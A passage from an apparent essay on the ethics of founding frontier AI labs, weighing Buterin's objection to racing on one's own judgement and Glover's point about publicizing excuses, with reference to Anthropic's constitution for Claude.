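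How Buterin's objection affects the verdict depends on why the rule is bad. If people are poor judges of their own trustworthiness, founders should lower their estimate of *R*, which raises the break-even fraction. If the problem is that several labs will follow the rule at once, founders should use the group's *d* and also count any extra recklessness the labs provoke in each other. The value of *d* stops mattering only if it is wrong to race on one's own judgement even when that judgement is correct and nobody copies it, and the golden rule alone doesn't establish that.

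Glover, a consequentialist, accepts that an excuse can be valid for one person and still do harm if many people come to believe it, in which case it may be better not to publicize it. This is awkward for a frontier lab, which can hardly keep its reasons secret because it needs them to attract staff and money. Anthropic states its version of the argument in the constitution for Claude, where any would-be founder who trusts their own judgement can read it and apply it to themselves.
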